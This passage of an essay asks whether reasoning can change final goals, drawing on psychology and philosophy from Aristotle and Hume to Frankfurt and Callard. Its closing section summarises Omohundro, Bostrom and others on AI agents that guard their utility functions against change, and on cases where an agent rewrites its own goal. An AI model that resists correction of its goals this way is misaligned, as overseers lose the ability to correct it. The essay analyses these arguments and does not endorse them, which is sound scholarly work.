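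Measurement error probably doesn't explain most of the gap between the two tests. Köllner and Schultheiss corrected for it, but for the stories they relied on agreement between scorers, which ignores variation from story to story. Before that correction, the correlation was about 0.095. Suppose the stories' true reliability were only 0.3 (1 means no error) and the questionnaires' were 0.75, about the average in the research. The standard correction divides 0.095 by the square root of 0.3 × 0.75, which gives 0.2. Even then, the two measures would share only 4 per cent of their variation.

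### From intention to action

Intentions are more specific than motives and, as expected, predict behaviour better. Prestwich (2015) cites a review of 422 studies, with 82,107 participants, in which intentions accounted for an average of 28 per cent of the variation in later behaviour. But people who intend to exercise often already do, so we can't tell from this figure how much a new intention would change what someone does. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, make this point about correlations in general.

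*Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025), the most recent major review, reports that intentions correlated with later behaviour at 0.42 across several hundred studies. The correlation fell to 0.22 when researchers controlled for people's past behaviour.

For a more direct answer, researchers run experiments in which they randomly assign people either to a treatment that strengthens an intention, such as a talk on the benefits of exercise, or to a comparison group, and then see what both groups do. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, found 47 such experiments. On average, compared with the other group, the treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations (*d* = 0.66) and behaviour by 0.36. The standard deviation measures how much individuals differ from one another.

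If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated groups had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of the comparison group, but acted on it more than just 64 per cent or so. With no effect, both figures would be 50. Suppose the comparison group exercises for 100 minutes a week, with a standard deviation of 50. If behaviour changed as much as intention did, the treated groups would exercise for 33 minutes more, but the observed change is equivalent to 18. These averages don't show whether everyone did a little more or a few people did a lot more.

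Conner and Norman compare these results with two later meta-analyses, one on diet and exercise and the other on exercise alone. They also describe 15 experiments in which the treatment did not significantly change intentions.

| Experiments | Change in intention (*d*) | Change in behaviour (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on various behaviours | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 25 on diet or exercise | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 11 on exercise | 0.45 | 0.15 |
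| 15 that failed to change intentions | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The treatments in the last row changed behaviour a little while hardly affecting what people intended, so they must have worked in some other way, perhaps by making people more confident. Some of the 0.36 in the first row probably came about in the same way, which would make the gap larger than it looks there. Intentions did matter, though, because the treatments that changed them most also tended to change behaviour most.

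People can fail to act on a stated goal even when no built-in goal overrides it. Some change their minds before they act. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable and at 0.27 among those whose intentions changed. Others lack the means. Intentions predict health behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, perhaps because they have less time, money or opportunity to carry them out.

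Feelings also matter. Conner and Norman compare how pleasant people find an activity with how good they think it is for them. Pleasantness predicts changes in their behaviour, and perceived benefit adds almost nothing to the prediction. Someone who takes up running because it is healthy, but hates it, is therefore less likely to keep it up.

### Plans, surroundings and habit

One way to narrow the gap between aims and actions is to decide in advance exactly when to act. The German psychologist Peter Gollwitzer called these "if this happens, I will do that" plans implementation intentions. Instead of resolving to swim more, someone might decide, "If I leave work on a Monday, I will go straight to the pool." They then have less to remember and decide when Monday comes. In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) analysed 94 tests of such plans and found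 an average effect size of 0.65 on goal achievement.

Later evidence has lowered that estimate. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) covered 642 tests. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation intentions*, the average effect was 0.36 across all outcomes, including thoughts and feelings, and 0.27 for behaviour. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, which inflates such averages. One correction left the overall figure almost unchanged at 0.35, but another cut it to 0.15. According to Silicon Canals, plans worked better when people were highly motivated, rehearsed the plan and put it in explicit if-then form. Plans seem to help people carry out aims they already care about, usually by a modest amount.

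An if-then plan works like a habit, in which a familiar setting triggers an action without a new decision. In a 2011 experiment, David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, even though they disliked the stale popcorn. When the researchers repeated the test in a meeting room, people with the same habit ate much less of the stale popcorn.

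Changing the surroundings can therefore give an intention more influence. Wood and two colleagues had earlier followed students who moved to a new university. Habits such as reading a newspaper tended to survive when the new surroundings resembled the old ones. When the surroundings differed, whether students read the paper depended more on their intentions. People can also make smaller changes to break a habit, such as no longer keeping biscuits in the house. As with the hunger striker whose appetite fades, the decision works by changing the conditions that produce the urge.

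### The white bear

Some aims are hard to carry out because pursuing them brings to mind the thing people are trying to avoid. In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and three colleagues asked students to say whatever came into their heads for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear. The students had to ring a bell whenever they thought of one, and on average they rang it more than once a minute. When they were then asked to think of a white bear for another five minutes, they did so more often than students who had been told to think of one from the start.

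Wegner later explained this with two processes. One is an effortful search for something else to think about. The other runs in the background and checks for the unwanted thought, so it has to keep some record of that thought. When the person is tired, distracted or no longer trying, the search weakens but the checking continues, and the thought of the bear returns. Abramowitz, Tolin and Street combined the controlled studies in 2001 and found a small to moderate rebound.

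Wegner's group also found a partial remedy. They told some students to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the white bear came to mind, and these students had less of a rebound. The instruction is in effect an if-then plan that gives the person something to do when the thought arrives, whereas "don't think of a white bear" only specifies what to avoid.

### Goals in automatic systems

The psychologist Keith Stanovich offered a general account of these conflicts in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). The robots are human beings, whom he describes, following the biologist Richard Dawkins, as vehicles that genes built to get themselves copied. Blackmore explains in a review of the book that a bacterium's genes can specify what it does in each situation. Genes can't do this for a complex animal, so they give it general goals and a flexible intelligence. NASA engineers did something similar with a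 Mars explorer because radio signals took too long for them to steer it from Earth.

Stanovich divides the human mind into the Autonomous Set of Systems (TASS) and an analytic system. TASS responds automatically and contains many of the goals that evolution built in. The analytic system reasons slowly, mostly in language. The two usually agree, but Metapsychology's *The Robot's Rebellion* explains that when a person's interests and their genes' interests conflict, TASS favours the genes. The analytic system can notice this and override it. Prospect's *What drives the human* gives the example of contraception, which lets people enjoy sex while defeating its evolutionary purpose. The same review concedes that TASS often overrides the analytic system when a person is tempted by a chocolate bar.

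To criticise a goal, people must be able to think about it without acting on it, an ability Stanovich calls decoupling. It lets them treat a goal as a possibility, ask what would follow from having it, and form preferences about their own preferences. Philosophy for Life's *Keith Stanovich and The Robot's Rebellion* gives the example of an addict who prefers to take heroin but would prefer not to have that preference. This higher-order preference gives the addict a reason to resist the drug, but it doesn't stop the craving, just as questioning thirst doesn't make it go away.

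It is less clear how far people can separate their own goals from those of their genes. The couple using contraception prevent reproduction, the evolutionary purpose of sexual pleasure, but they are still pursuing the pleasure, which evolution also gave them. They rebel by serving one built-in goal at the expense of another, using the analytic system to work out how.

Stanovich thinks people can state a goal without it being their own. In the Beautiful Minds interview *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, he says that memes, ideas that spread from person to person, also pursue their own goals from the automatic part of the mind. People can pick up a principle from others and recite it sincerely without ever examining it.

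### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In a famous example from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, a boy named Huck helps Jim, an enslaved man, escape down the Mississippi on a raft. As they approach the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience torments him. He has learned in rural Missouri to see Jim as the property of Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm, and he believes that helping Jim is stealing from her. He resolves to turn Jim in and sets off for the shore in a canoe.

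Jim calls after Huck that he is the only friend Jim has. Huck feels sick but paddles on. Two men hunting for runaway slaves then ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white. He regards this as weakness. His built-in motive overrides his stated goal of turning Jim in, and almost every modern reader is glad that it does.

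Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that all the arguments are on the side of Huck's conscience, which gives him principles and considerations, while his sympathy for Jim gives him only a feeling. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) notes the implication that Huck does the right thing because irrationality triumphs over reason.

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly disagrees. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she argues that Huck has seen, over many days with Jim, that Jim hopes, worries and cares about others much as he does. Huck never concludes that Jim is a person with the same claims as anyone else, but what he has seen affects how he acts. On her account, Huck protects Jim for a good reason that he can't put into words, so he deserves credit for it.

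The text gives some support to both Bennett and Arpaly. As Bennett says, Huck never weighs Jim's friendship as a consideration. But his resolve weakens just when Jim speaks of friendship and trust, which suggests that he is responding to Jim himself rather than feeling a general reluctance to cause trouble. If Arpaly is right, a motive that people can't state may reflect facts that their stated principles leave out.

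People can also override their sympathy to follow a bad principle. Bennett's example is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. Himmler told SS generals that they should be proud of having carried out mass murder while remaining "decent fellows". He wanted his men to keep their human feelings and act against them, and he suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions that his doctor attributed to this conflict. He overrode his sympathy in the same sense that the hunger strikers overrode their hunger, so being able to act on a stated goal despite great suffering doesn't show whether the goal is good.

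Bennett thinks people should sometimes act against their sympathies. For example, a mother whose sick child screams at the sight of a doctor should hand the child over anyway. Principles also help people behave well when they are angry or depressed and feel little sympathy for anyone. He recommends testing principles against sympathies and being willing to revise them. He thinks the poet Wilfred Owen did this when the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a near-pacifist.

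Back on the raft, Huck reasons that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, so there is no point in learning to do right. He decides to do "whichever come handiest at the time", and it doesn't occur to him that the principle about property might be wrong.

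## Can reasoning lead someone to give up a final goal?

Huck could have questioned his principle about property by asking what it was for. If respecting property matters because it lets people live securely, a rule that makes Jim someone's property works against that purpose. A final goal serves no further purpose, so nobody can criticise it in this way. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can assess such goals by reasoning at all.

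People sometimes keep a final goal even when they seem to have changed it. If a woman who wants to be a good mother decides that this means spending more time at home and earning less, she has made her goal more precise. If she leaves a party because her son is ill, one final goal has outweighed another, and she may still wish she were at the party. She gives up a final goal only if she stops wanting the thing for its own sake.

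### Aristotle on means and ends

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. They take the end for granted and work backwards, asking what would produce it and what would produce that, until they reach something they can do now. If they meet an impossible step, such as needing money they can't get, they give up the search. Aristotle also thought deliberation has to stop somewhere, or it would go on forever.

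People can stop pursuing a goal and still wish for it. Aristotle separates choice, which concerns things in a person's power, from wish, which can be for anything, including immortality. Someone who stops looking for a way to live forever can still wish there were one.

Later in the same work, he says that people with practical wisdom deliberate well about what makes for a good life in general. That sounds like deliberation about an end, and many modern scholars conclude that he never meant to rule it out. The Greek phrase that translators render as "means" is closer to "things toward the end", and these scholars think it includes deciding what counts as the end.

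Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation About Ends*, objects that this reading erases the distinction Aristotle was drawing. On her account, he used "deliberation" only for reasoning about what is in our power to do, and our ultimate ends aren't in our power because nature sets them, partly through language and politics. People can still examine and define their ends, but Aristotle uses other verbs for that. If she is right, Aristotle thought people could reason a great deal about their ends but could not choose new ones.

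### Hume's argument

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), gave reason a smaller part. He set out to prove that reason alone can never move the will and can never oppose a passion, his word for desires and aversions as well as emotions. His main argument has six steps:

1. Reason does two things. It traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and it discovers facts from experience, above all about causes and effects.
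2. Tracing relations between ideas never moves anyone by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt.
3. Discovering causes and effects moves people only if they already care about one or the other. The prospect of pain or pleasure supplies the impulse, and reason directs it.
4. Reason alone therefore never produces an action.
5. Only an impulse in the opposite direction can hold back a passion.
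6. Reason alone produces no impulses, so it can't hold back a passion either.

Hume concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". His second argument for this is about truth. A belief can be false because it represents something and may represent it wrongly, but Hume thinks a passion represents nothing. Being angry no more refers to another object than being thirsty, sick or more than five feet tall does. Since reason is concerned with truth and falsehood, a passion can't contradict it.

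Hume does let people call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief that something exists or leads someone to choose means that won't work. In both cases, the belief is at fault, and the passion ends without a struggle once the person sees the mistake. Someone who longs for a fruit because they expect it to taste excellent stops longing for it when they learn that it doesn't, but they still like excellent fruit. Beyond these cases, Hume holds that even preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason.

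Hume argues that when cool reflection seems to defeat temptation, people are mistaking a calm passion for reason. Calm passions such as benevolence, love of life and kindness to children often produce little feeling, so people don't notice them when they prevail. Hume thinks that what we call strength of mind is the victory of calm passions over violent ones. He would presumably describe a hunger striker's resolve in the same way.

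The first step is the weak point. If reason can also discover that something is worth wanting, Hume's list is incomplete and the fourth step doesn't follow. His argument about truth doesn't rule this out, because it shows at most that a desire is neither true nor false, and the belief that something is worth wanting could still be true or false. His opponents still have to explain how such a belief could motivate someone who didn't already care, which has proved hard.

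### Making a vague goal precise

Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, uses a transport system called Aramis to illustrate how much thinking a goal can require. French public bodies and the firm Matra Transport spent about half a billion francs on it during the 1970s and 1980s. The passenger would sit down, enter a destination and travel there without stops or changes. Anyone who spends hours in traffic might want this, but the goal was too vague for anyone to work out which parts to order, so the designers had to finish deciding what they wanted before they could look for ways to achieve it.

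Several philosophers think that ordinary deliberation is largely like this. Aurel Kolnai titled a paper from the early 1960s "Deliberation is of Ends", and *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* credits him with the view that all genuinely practical reasoning concerns ends. A choice between trains suggests why someone might think so. The fast train and the cheap one are both means of reaching Edinburgh, but a traveller who hesitates between them is weighing an extra hour with a friend against money for something else. The traveller keeps both goals, however, and only puts one ahead of the other for that day.

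Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, distinguishes two ways something can be "toward" an end. It can be a means to the end, as a drug is a means of relieving pain, or it can be part of the end, as a conversation with friends might be part of a good evening. To find the parts, a person has to work out what the end is, and Wiggins takes Aristotle to treat this as an intellectual problem. Wiggins also argues that people wish for the good because they think it good, and don't merely think it good because they wish for it, which reverses the order Hume's view suggests.

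One worry remains, that people may fill in vague goals however they please. Henry Richardson proposed a test in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986). A person should specify an end so that it fits as well as possible with all their other ends. Suppose the mother in the earlier example also wants to keep her promises and to go on painting. She can reject a version of good motherhood that would require her to be at home every hour of the day, because it would conflict with her other ends. In *Specifying ends* (1994), Richardson adds that goals and rules need not be absolute. "Be at home for the children" can become "be at home for the children on school nights" without anyone deducing the second from the first.

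Richardson also responds to people who think that rational choice needs a common measure, so that anyone comparing painting with parenthood must treat both as sources of some single good. According to Garver's review, which shares the book's title, *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, Richardson replies that many of people's firmest judgements are about particular cases, and that people hold these more confidently than any general principle that would supply the measure. The person deliberating decides when the reasoning has gone far enough.

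Whether such reasoning removes a final goal depends on the case. Garver imagines someone who wants to be a doctor, learns what the life involves, and comes to prefer law school. If medicine appealed to them as a way to earn respect, they have changed only the means. In his other example, someone who at first wants national security comes to want courageous deeds for their own sake, so thinking about what to do has added a final goal.

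The specifiers' best example is a goal that people want both for itself and as part of something larger. Aristotle counts honour among the parts of happiness. Someone might compare honour with friendship and health, decide that it has no place in a happy life, and then stop caring about it. That person would have lost a final goal but kept the wish for happiness that made the comparison possible. Hume could say that this wish caused the change, but he would still have to admit that thinking about one final goal had led the person to lose another.

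Garver is persuaded by Richardson but suspects that people resist the idea for practical reasons. A goal accepted because of an argument can later be revised, so people may feel safer accepting it without any argument.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

The British philosopher Derek Parfit attacked Hume more directly. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures much as other people do, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. But beforehand, he would rather book an agonising operation for next Tuesday than a much less painful one for Wednesday.

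The man knows which operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. Since he has no false beliefs and his means suit his ends, Hume has no grounds for calling his preference for the more painful Tuesday operation unreasonable. Parfit thinks it is plainly irrational, because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less.

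A follower of Hume can point out that the man is at odds with himself. Every so often he spends a Tuesday in agony that he arranged, wishing he had chosen otherwise. That conflict might explain our reaction without any appeal to irrational aims. The American philosopher Sharon Street has argued along these lines that if we fill in the story to make the man fully coherent, he becomes very strange but no longer clearly irrational. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* notes that arguments from such cases fail to convince anyone who doesn't share the intuition.

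Suppose, though, that Parfit is right and the man comes to agree with him. He might begin to dread pain on Tuesdays as he does on other days, in which case he would have changed one of his basic concerns because of an argument. He might instead remain indifferent but book the Wednesday operation because he doesn't want to act irrationally, in which case another goal would have outweighed the indifference. Or he might decide that he had wanted to avoid pain all along, and had been mistaken to think this aim allowed an exception for Tuesdays. The example is about whether someone can be wrong to have an aim, and leaves open what would happen to the aim once the person saw that it was wrong to have it.

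### Reasons that start from existing motives

The English philosopher Bernard Williams restated the Humean position while conceding much to its critics. His paper *Internal and external reasons*, first published in 1979, begins with what he calls the "sub-Humean model", on which people have a reason to do whatever serves one of their desires. He finds this too simple, because someone who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. He concludes that a person's reasons depend on what they would want to do without the false belief.

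For Williams, deliberation starts from a person's "subjective motivational set", which includes loyalties, projects, habits of emotional response and tendencies to value things, as well as desires in the narrow sense. By deliberating, the person can put these in order, weigh them against each other or work out what would satisfy a vague wish, such as the wish for an entertaining evening. In his later wording, a person has a reason to do something only if a sound deliberative route leads to it from their existing set. He calls such reasons internal, and he doubts that there are any external reasons, which would apply to someone whatever their motives.

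Williams takes his example from Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave, whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argues that a reason for Owen to enlist must be able to explain his enlisting. Suppose Owen comes to believe his family and joins up. If he reached that belief by reasoning from something he cared about, perhaps his family's good opinion, the reason was internal. Otherwise, pressure or fear may have changed his mind, but he didn't reason his way to the belief.

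This puts Williams at odds with Kant. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) explains that, for Kant, knowing that something is right is enough to give a person a reason to do it. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard replied in 1986 that Williams's requirement can't settle the dispute, because if being rational already involves caring about certain things, then every rational person has a deliberative route to them. John McDowell objected that someone might come to see a real reason through a conversion or a better upbringing, with no deliberative route from their old motives. Williams could accept that this can happen but deny that the person had the reason beforehand.

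Williams's account also leaves more room for changing final goals than its reputation suggests. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* lists him with Kolnai as thinking that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. According to *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason*, he believes that imagination rather than rules guides deliberation, so there may be no definite answer to what someone has reason to do. In the 1979 paper, he allows that a person who vividly imagines getting what they want may lose the desire for it. Someone who has always wanted fame for its own sake might picture being recognised on every trip to the shops and find they no longer want it. A Humean can therefore accept that thinking sometimes ends a final desire, but Williams denies that it could do so without help from the person's other motives.

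### The toxin puzzle

A person can conclude that there is good reason to want something and still not want it. Someone who is depressed may know that an evening with friends would be worthwhile but have no desire to go. A reason to have a desire can also come from the benefits of having it rather than from the thing desired. Loving a partner's favourite sport, for example, would be convenient even if the sport is dull. Parfit called such reasons "state-given" and contrasted them with "object-given" reasons, which come from the thing itself.

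In 1983 the American philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case in which a person can earn a large sum just for being in a certain state of mind. An eccentric billionaire shows Anna a toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention. If she passes, the money will reach her account in the morning, and she can keep it whether or not she drinks the toxin. She may not hire a hypnotist, arrange a penalty for backing out, or make herself forget the terms.

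If Anna would pay $10,000 to avoid a day of illness, the outcomes are worth the following to her.

| | Anna drinks | Anna doesn't drink |
|---|---|---|
| She intended to drink at midnight | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| She didn't intend to drink | –$10,000 | $0 |

By the afternoon, nothing she does can change what the scanner found. If it found the intention, she ends up with $990,000 if she drinks the toxin and $1,000,000 if she doesn't. If it didn't, she loses $10,000 by drinking and nothing by not drinking. Either way, she is $10,000 better off not drinking, and she can work this out before midnight. Because she can't intend to drink while expecting to decide against it, she fails to form the intention and gets nothing.

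The prize gives Anna a good reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. Intending to drink means having settled on drinking, and for that she needs a reason to drink. Kavka concluded that people can't intend whatever they would like to, any more than they can believe whatever they would like to. A prize for having a final goal would raise a similar problem, even though a final goal is not an intention. If the billionaire offered a million dollars for wanting to be ill for its own sake, Anna would want the money but still see nothing good about being ill.

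The Canadian-American philosopher David Gauthier disagreed about whether Anna could form the intention. He thought she should compare whole plans. She can't plan to intend to drink and then not drink, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. Of the plans she can adopt, drinking brings $990,000 and not drinking brings nothing. Carrying out the better plan is then rational, because even while drinking she is far better off than if she had never adopted it. If she accepts this, she has a reason to drink and can sincerely intend to do so.

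Most critics reply that the comparison with $0 no longer applies by the afternoon, because Anna already has the money and drinking only makes her ill. Gauthier can point out that people who reason as his critics do never get the million. The critics can agree, and say that the billionaire is rewarding irrationality. The two sides disagree about whether a rational person judges each act by its consequences from then on or by the plan it belongs to. Even on Gauthier's view, Anna still wants to avoid illness, but the plan overrides that wish.

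### Wanting to want something

The addict in Stanovich's account would prefer not to prefer heroin. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such cases central to the theory of the will. He distinguished first-order desires, for things like a drink or a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have another desire. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what their craving feels like. The doctor has a second-order desire to crave the drug but doesn't want to take it.

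An unwilling addict wants his desire to stay clean to govern what he does. Frankfurt called this a second-order volition and thought that having such volitions was essential to being a person. The American philosopher Gary Watson replied in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, and that being about a desire doesn't explain why it should have more authority. Whoever is right, the addict still needs a way to get rid of the craving.

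Frankfurt later described goals that people neither can nor want to give up. In his example, a mother thinks carefully, concludes that it would be best to have her child adopted, and decides to go ahead, but when the moment comes, she can't do it. She hasn't found a flaw in her reasoning, and no outside force prevents her. Frankfurt called this "volitional necessity". It differs from addiction because she doesn't want to be rid of the love that stops her.

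Huck behaves similarly when he fails to betray Jim, except that he is ashamed of it. If Frankfurt is right, an argument against a final goal can be convincing, and even lead someone to decide to give the goal up, without weakening the goal. Such goals aren't necessarily permanent, since people do stop loving one another. But the mother couldn't stop loving her child by deciding to, just as a thirsty person can't decide not to be thirsty.

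### Finding out and making up one's mind

A woman wondering whether she wants children could look for evidence. She might notice that she lingers near playgrounds, or ask what her sister remembers her saying over the years. She would then be trying to discover a fact about herself, as an observer might. She could also think about what raising children would be like, what she would give up and whether it would be worth it. She would then be making up her mind, and if all goes well, reaching a conclusion about children is how she comes to want them or not. This contrast is the central idea of the philosopher Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001).

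Moran thinks people normally take the second approach to their own attitudes, and that something has gone wrong when they can take only the first. He gives the example of someone in psychoanalysis who accepts, on good evidence, that she believes her brother has betrayed her. When she considers what he did, she finds no betrayal. She can report that she has the belief but can't express it as her own view of him. A person who learns from a picture-story test that she has a strong need for power might be in the same position.

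The reverse mistake is to treat a decision as a fact to observe. Moran takes from Jean-Paul Sartre the case of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. Back at the gaming table, the gambler expects his resolution to keep him from playing. He finds that it can't, because it was only his own decision and he has to make it again.

A person can change a desire by making up their mind only if the desire depends on their view of its object. Moran accepts that some desires, such as hunger and fatigue, can come over people without any such view. A wish to change jobs usually depends on beliefs about the new job, and may disappear if the person gives up those beliefs. Final goals include both kinds. Someone might value scholarship for its own sake because they think knowledge is worth having, and stop valuing it if they become convinced that knowledge isn't worth having. Hume would suspect a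 hidden passion behind that change, while Moran would say that the desire had depended on the judgement from the start. If the judgement changes but the desire persists, the person is again an observer of the desire and has to look for another way to change it.

### Indirect routes

In the *Pensées*, published in 1670 after his death, the French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal argues that belief in God is the better bet, since the believer risks a finite stake for an infinite gain. His imagined listener accepts this but protests that he still can't believe. Pascal tells him to stop looking for more proofs and try to weaken his passions. He should do what others once in his position did: take holy water, have masses said, and act as if he believed. In time, Pascal says, this will make him believe.

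Like Anna, the listener can't enter a state of mind just because it would benefit him. But he has years instead of an evening, and no rule stops him from using causes other than reasons to get there. Kavka had to ban hypnotists because such methods could work. Pascal's immediate aim is to change a belief, but he expects the man's goals to change too. He promises the man that he will lose his taste for luxury and glory and become humble, grateful and generous.

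If that happened, the man's reasoning would have led him to give up final goals in the way that a hunger striker's reasoning leads to the loss of appetite. He would have decided by reasoning, but habit would have changed his goals. His reasoning would also have depended on a goal he already had, since he wanted the infinite gain. He may end up worshipping God for God's own sake and find that first motive embarrassing.

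The American philosopher Agnes Callard thinks people can be guided by a value before they have fully acquired it. One of her main examples in *Aspiration* (2018) is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to learn to love classical music. For now, it tends to bore her, and she may need to promise herself some chocolate to get through a symphony. But she is there for the value of music, which she knows she doesn't yet properly grasp, and neither the chocolate nor her present enjoyment would adequately explain why she takes the class. Callard calls a reason like hers "proleptic", meaning that it anticipates something the person will understand better later.

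Callard offers this as a way out of a dilemma about changing one's own values. A new value that follows from the old ones isn't really new, but adopting one that doesn't follow seems arbitrary. Callard's aspirant works towards the value gradually and treats her later self as the better judge of what she was doing. This account also challenges Williams, because no sound reasoning seems to lead from the student's present motives to loving music for its own sake. He could answer that the student already wants to become someone who loves it, and that her reasoning can start from this desire. Callard would reply that the desire makes sense only as an early, imperfect response to the value of music.

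Callard's method requires the person to understand more along the way than Pascal's does. A pill that produced belief would have suited Pascal's listener, if it worked, but a pill that made Callard's student enjoy symphonies wouldn't teach her to hear what is good in them. Both methods are better at producing new goals than at removing old ones, which may simply fade. A student who took the class partly to impress her friends could find, a few years later, that she goes to concerts alone and has stopped caring what they think of her taste.

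## Would an agent rewrite the objective it maximises?

A program that could edit its own code might be able to replace its objective as easily as any other line in a file, whereas a person who wants to stop caring about something usually has to rely on habit, new surroundings or time. But the program could use only its current objective to decide whether to make the change. For this reason, several computer scientists and philosophers think it would normally keep that objective.

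### Judging a new goal by the old one

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) predicts in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an idealised agent acts to maximise that number.

Omohundro argues that nearly any goal gives a system a reason to edit its own software, because a faster algorithm would improve its performance from then on. But an edit that even slightly altered the goal would make its future behaviour worse by its present standards, so it also has a reason to examine every edit and reject any that would change its goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a lecture on the same subject, Omohundro (2009) imagines an agent that loves books and picks up from an arsonist the goal of burning them. The agent would then be working against its original goal as well as neglecting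 it.

An agent that still has its final goals tomorrow is more likely to promote them, so it has a reason today to prevent changes to them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this aim goal-content integrity in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It doesn't apply to subgoals, which an intelligent agent will revise all the time as it learns. Bostrom considers this aim in a sense more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself to another computer may not need the original to survive, so long as something continues to pursue its goal.

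Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives". Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests a felt pull that willpower might sometimes resist, as people resist thirst. He points out that nobody would say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, though most do it to avoid trouble that would upset their other plans. In the same way, an agent can protect its goal without any special attachment to it, as long as the goal concerns the future and the agent can predict what it would do with a different one. The argument shares Hume's assumption that deliberation has to start from an existing motive.

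### When a goal recommends its own replacement

If an agent protects its goal only as a means to achieving it, the agent should stop protecting the goal whenever changing it would better achieve the original goal. Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which this could happen.

An agent may have reason to change its goals when other agents can see them. A trading program might miss good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its side of a bargain. It could then give itself the final goal of honouring its commitments and let its partners check the code. Omohundro describes a harsher version, in which an agent adds a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when doing so harms the agent too, and shows its enemies the change. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, also suggest that a system might edit its utility function to cooperate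 and bargain better. Such a system could even win the prize in Kavka's toxin puzzle, if the billionaire let it edit itself. Anna couldn't make herself intend to drink the toxin, but the system could give itself a wish to drink it, pass the scan and accept the harm in return for the prize.

Other agents may also care what an agent's goals are. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) imagines an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. A stronger AI, which wants to preserve ecosystems, captures it and can read its code. If the prisoner refuses to adopt the ecosystem goal, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across. If the prisoner agrees, the captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the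 prisoner rewrites its goal. Häggström adds that one recent and disputed theory of rational choice, designed partly to protect agents against blackmail, might advise the prisoner to refuse.

The two remaining cases don't involve other agents. An agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that acts from compassion. And if part of an agent's utility function takes up a lot of memory but will probably never affect a decision, the agent may do better to delete it and reuse the space. Omohundro also mentions this possibility but thinks it unlikely to matter much.

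In all these cases, changing the goal serves the agent's old goal. So they contradict the claim that a rational agent never changes its final goal, but they are consistent with the claim that it uses its present goal to decide.

People are harder to fit into this pattern. Bostrom observes that we often seem happy to let our final goals drift, perhaps because we don't know precisely what they are. Often only our beliefs about our goals change, but he thinks we sometimes willingly change the goals themselves. For example, someone who doesn't care much about children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that this person might already value becoming someone who cares in that way, or might want to be a parent and accept the new goal as part of the role. In either case, the decision follows from an earlier goal, though many parents would find it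 hard to say which one.

### Three agents that can edit themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) expressed the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds only for some agent designs. At every step in their model, an agent acts on the world and selects the utility function it will use from the next step onwards, which can be the one it already has. The agent then receives an observation from the world.

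A utility function in the model gives each step a score from 0 to 1, based on everything the agent has done and observed so far. The agent adds up the scores it expects but gives later ones less weight. If the coming steps score *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub> and so on, their total value is

*x*<sub>1</sub> + γ*x*<sub>2</sub> + γ²*x*<sub>3</sub> + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A perfect score at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), and no future can be worth more. With γ at 0.9, the maximum is 10.

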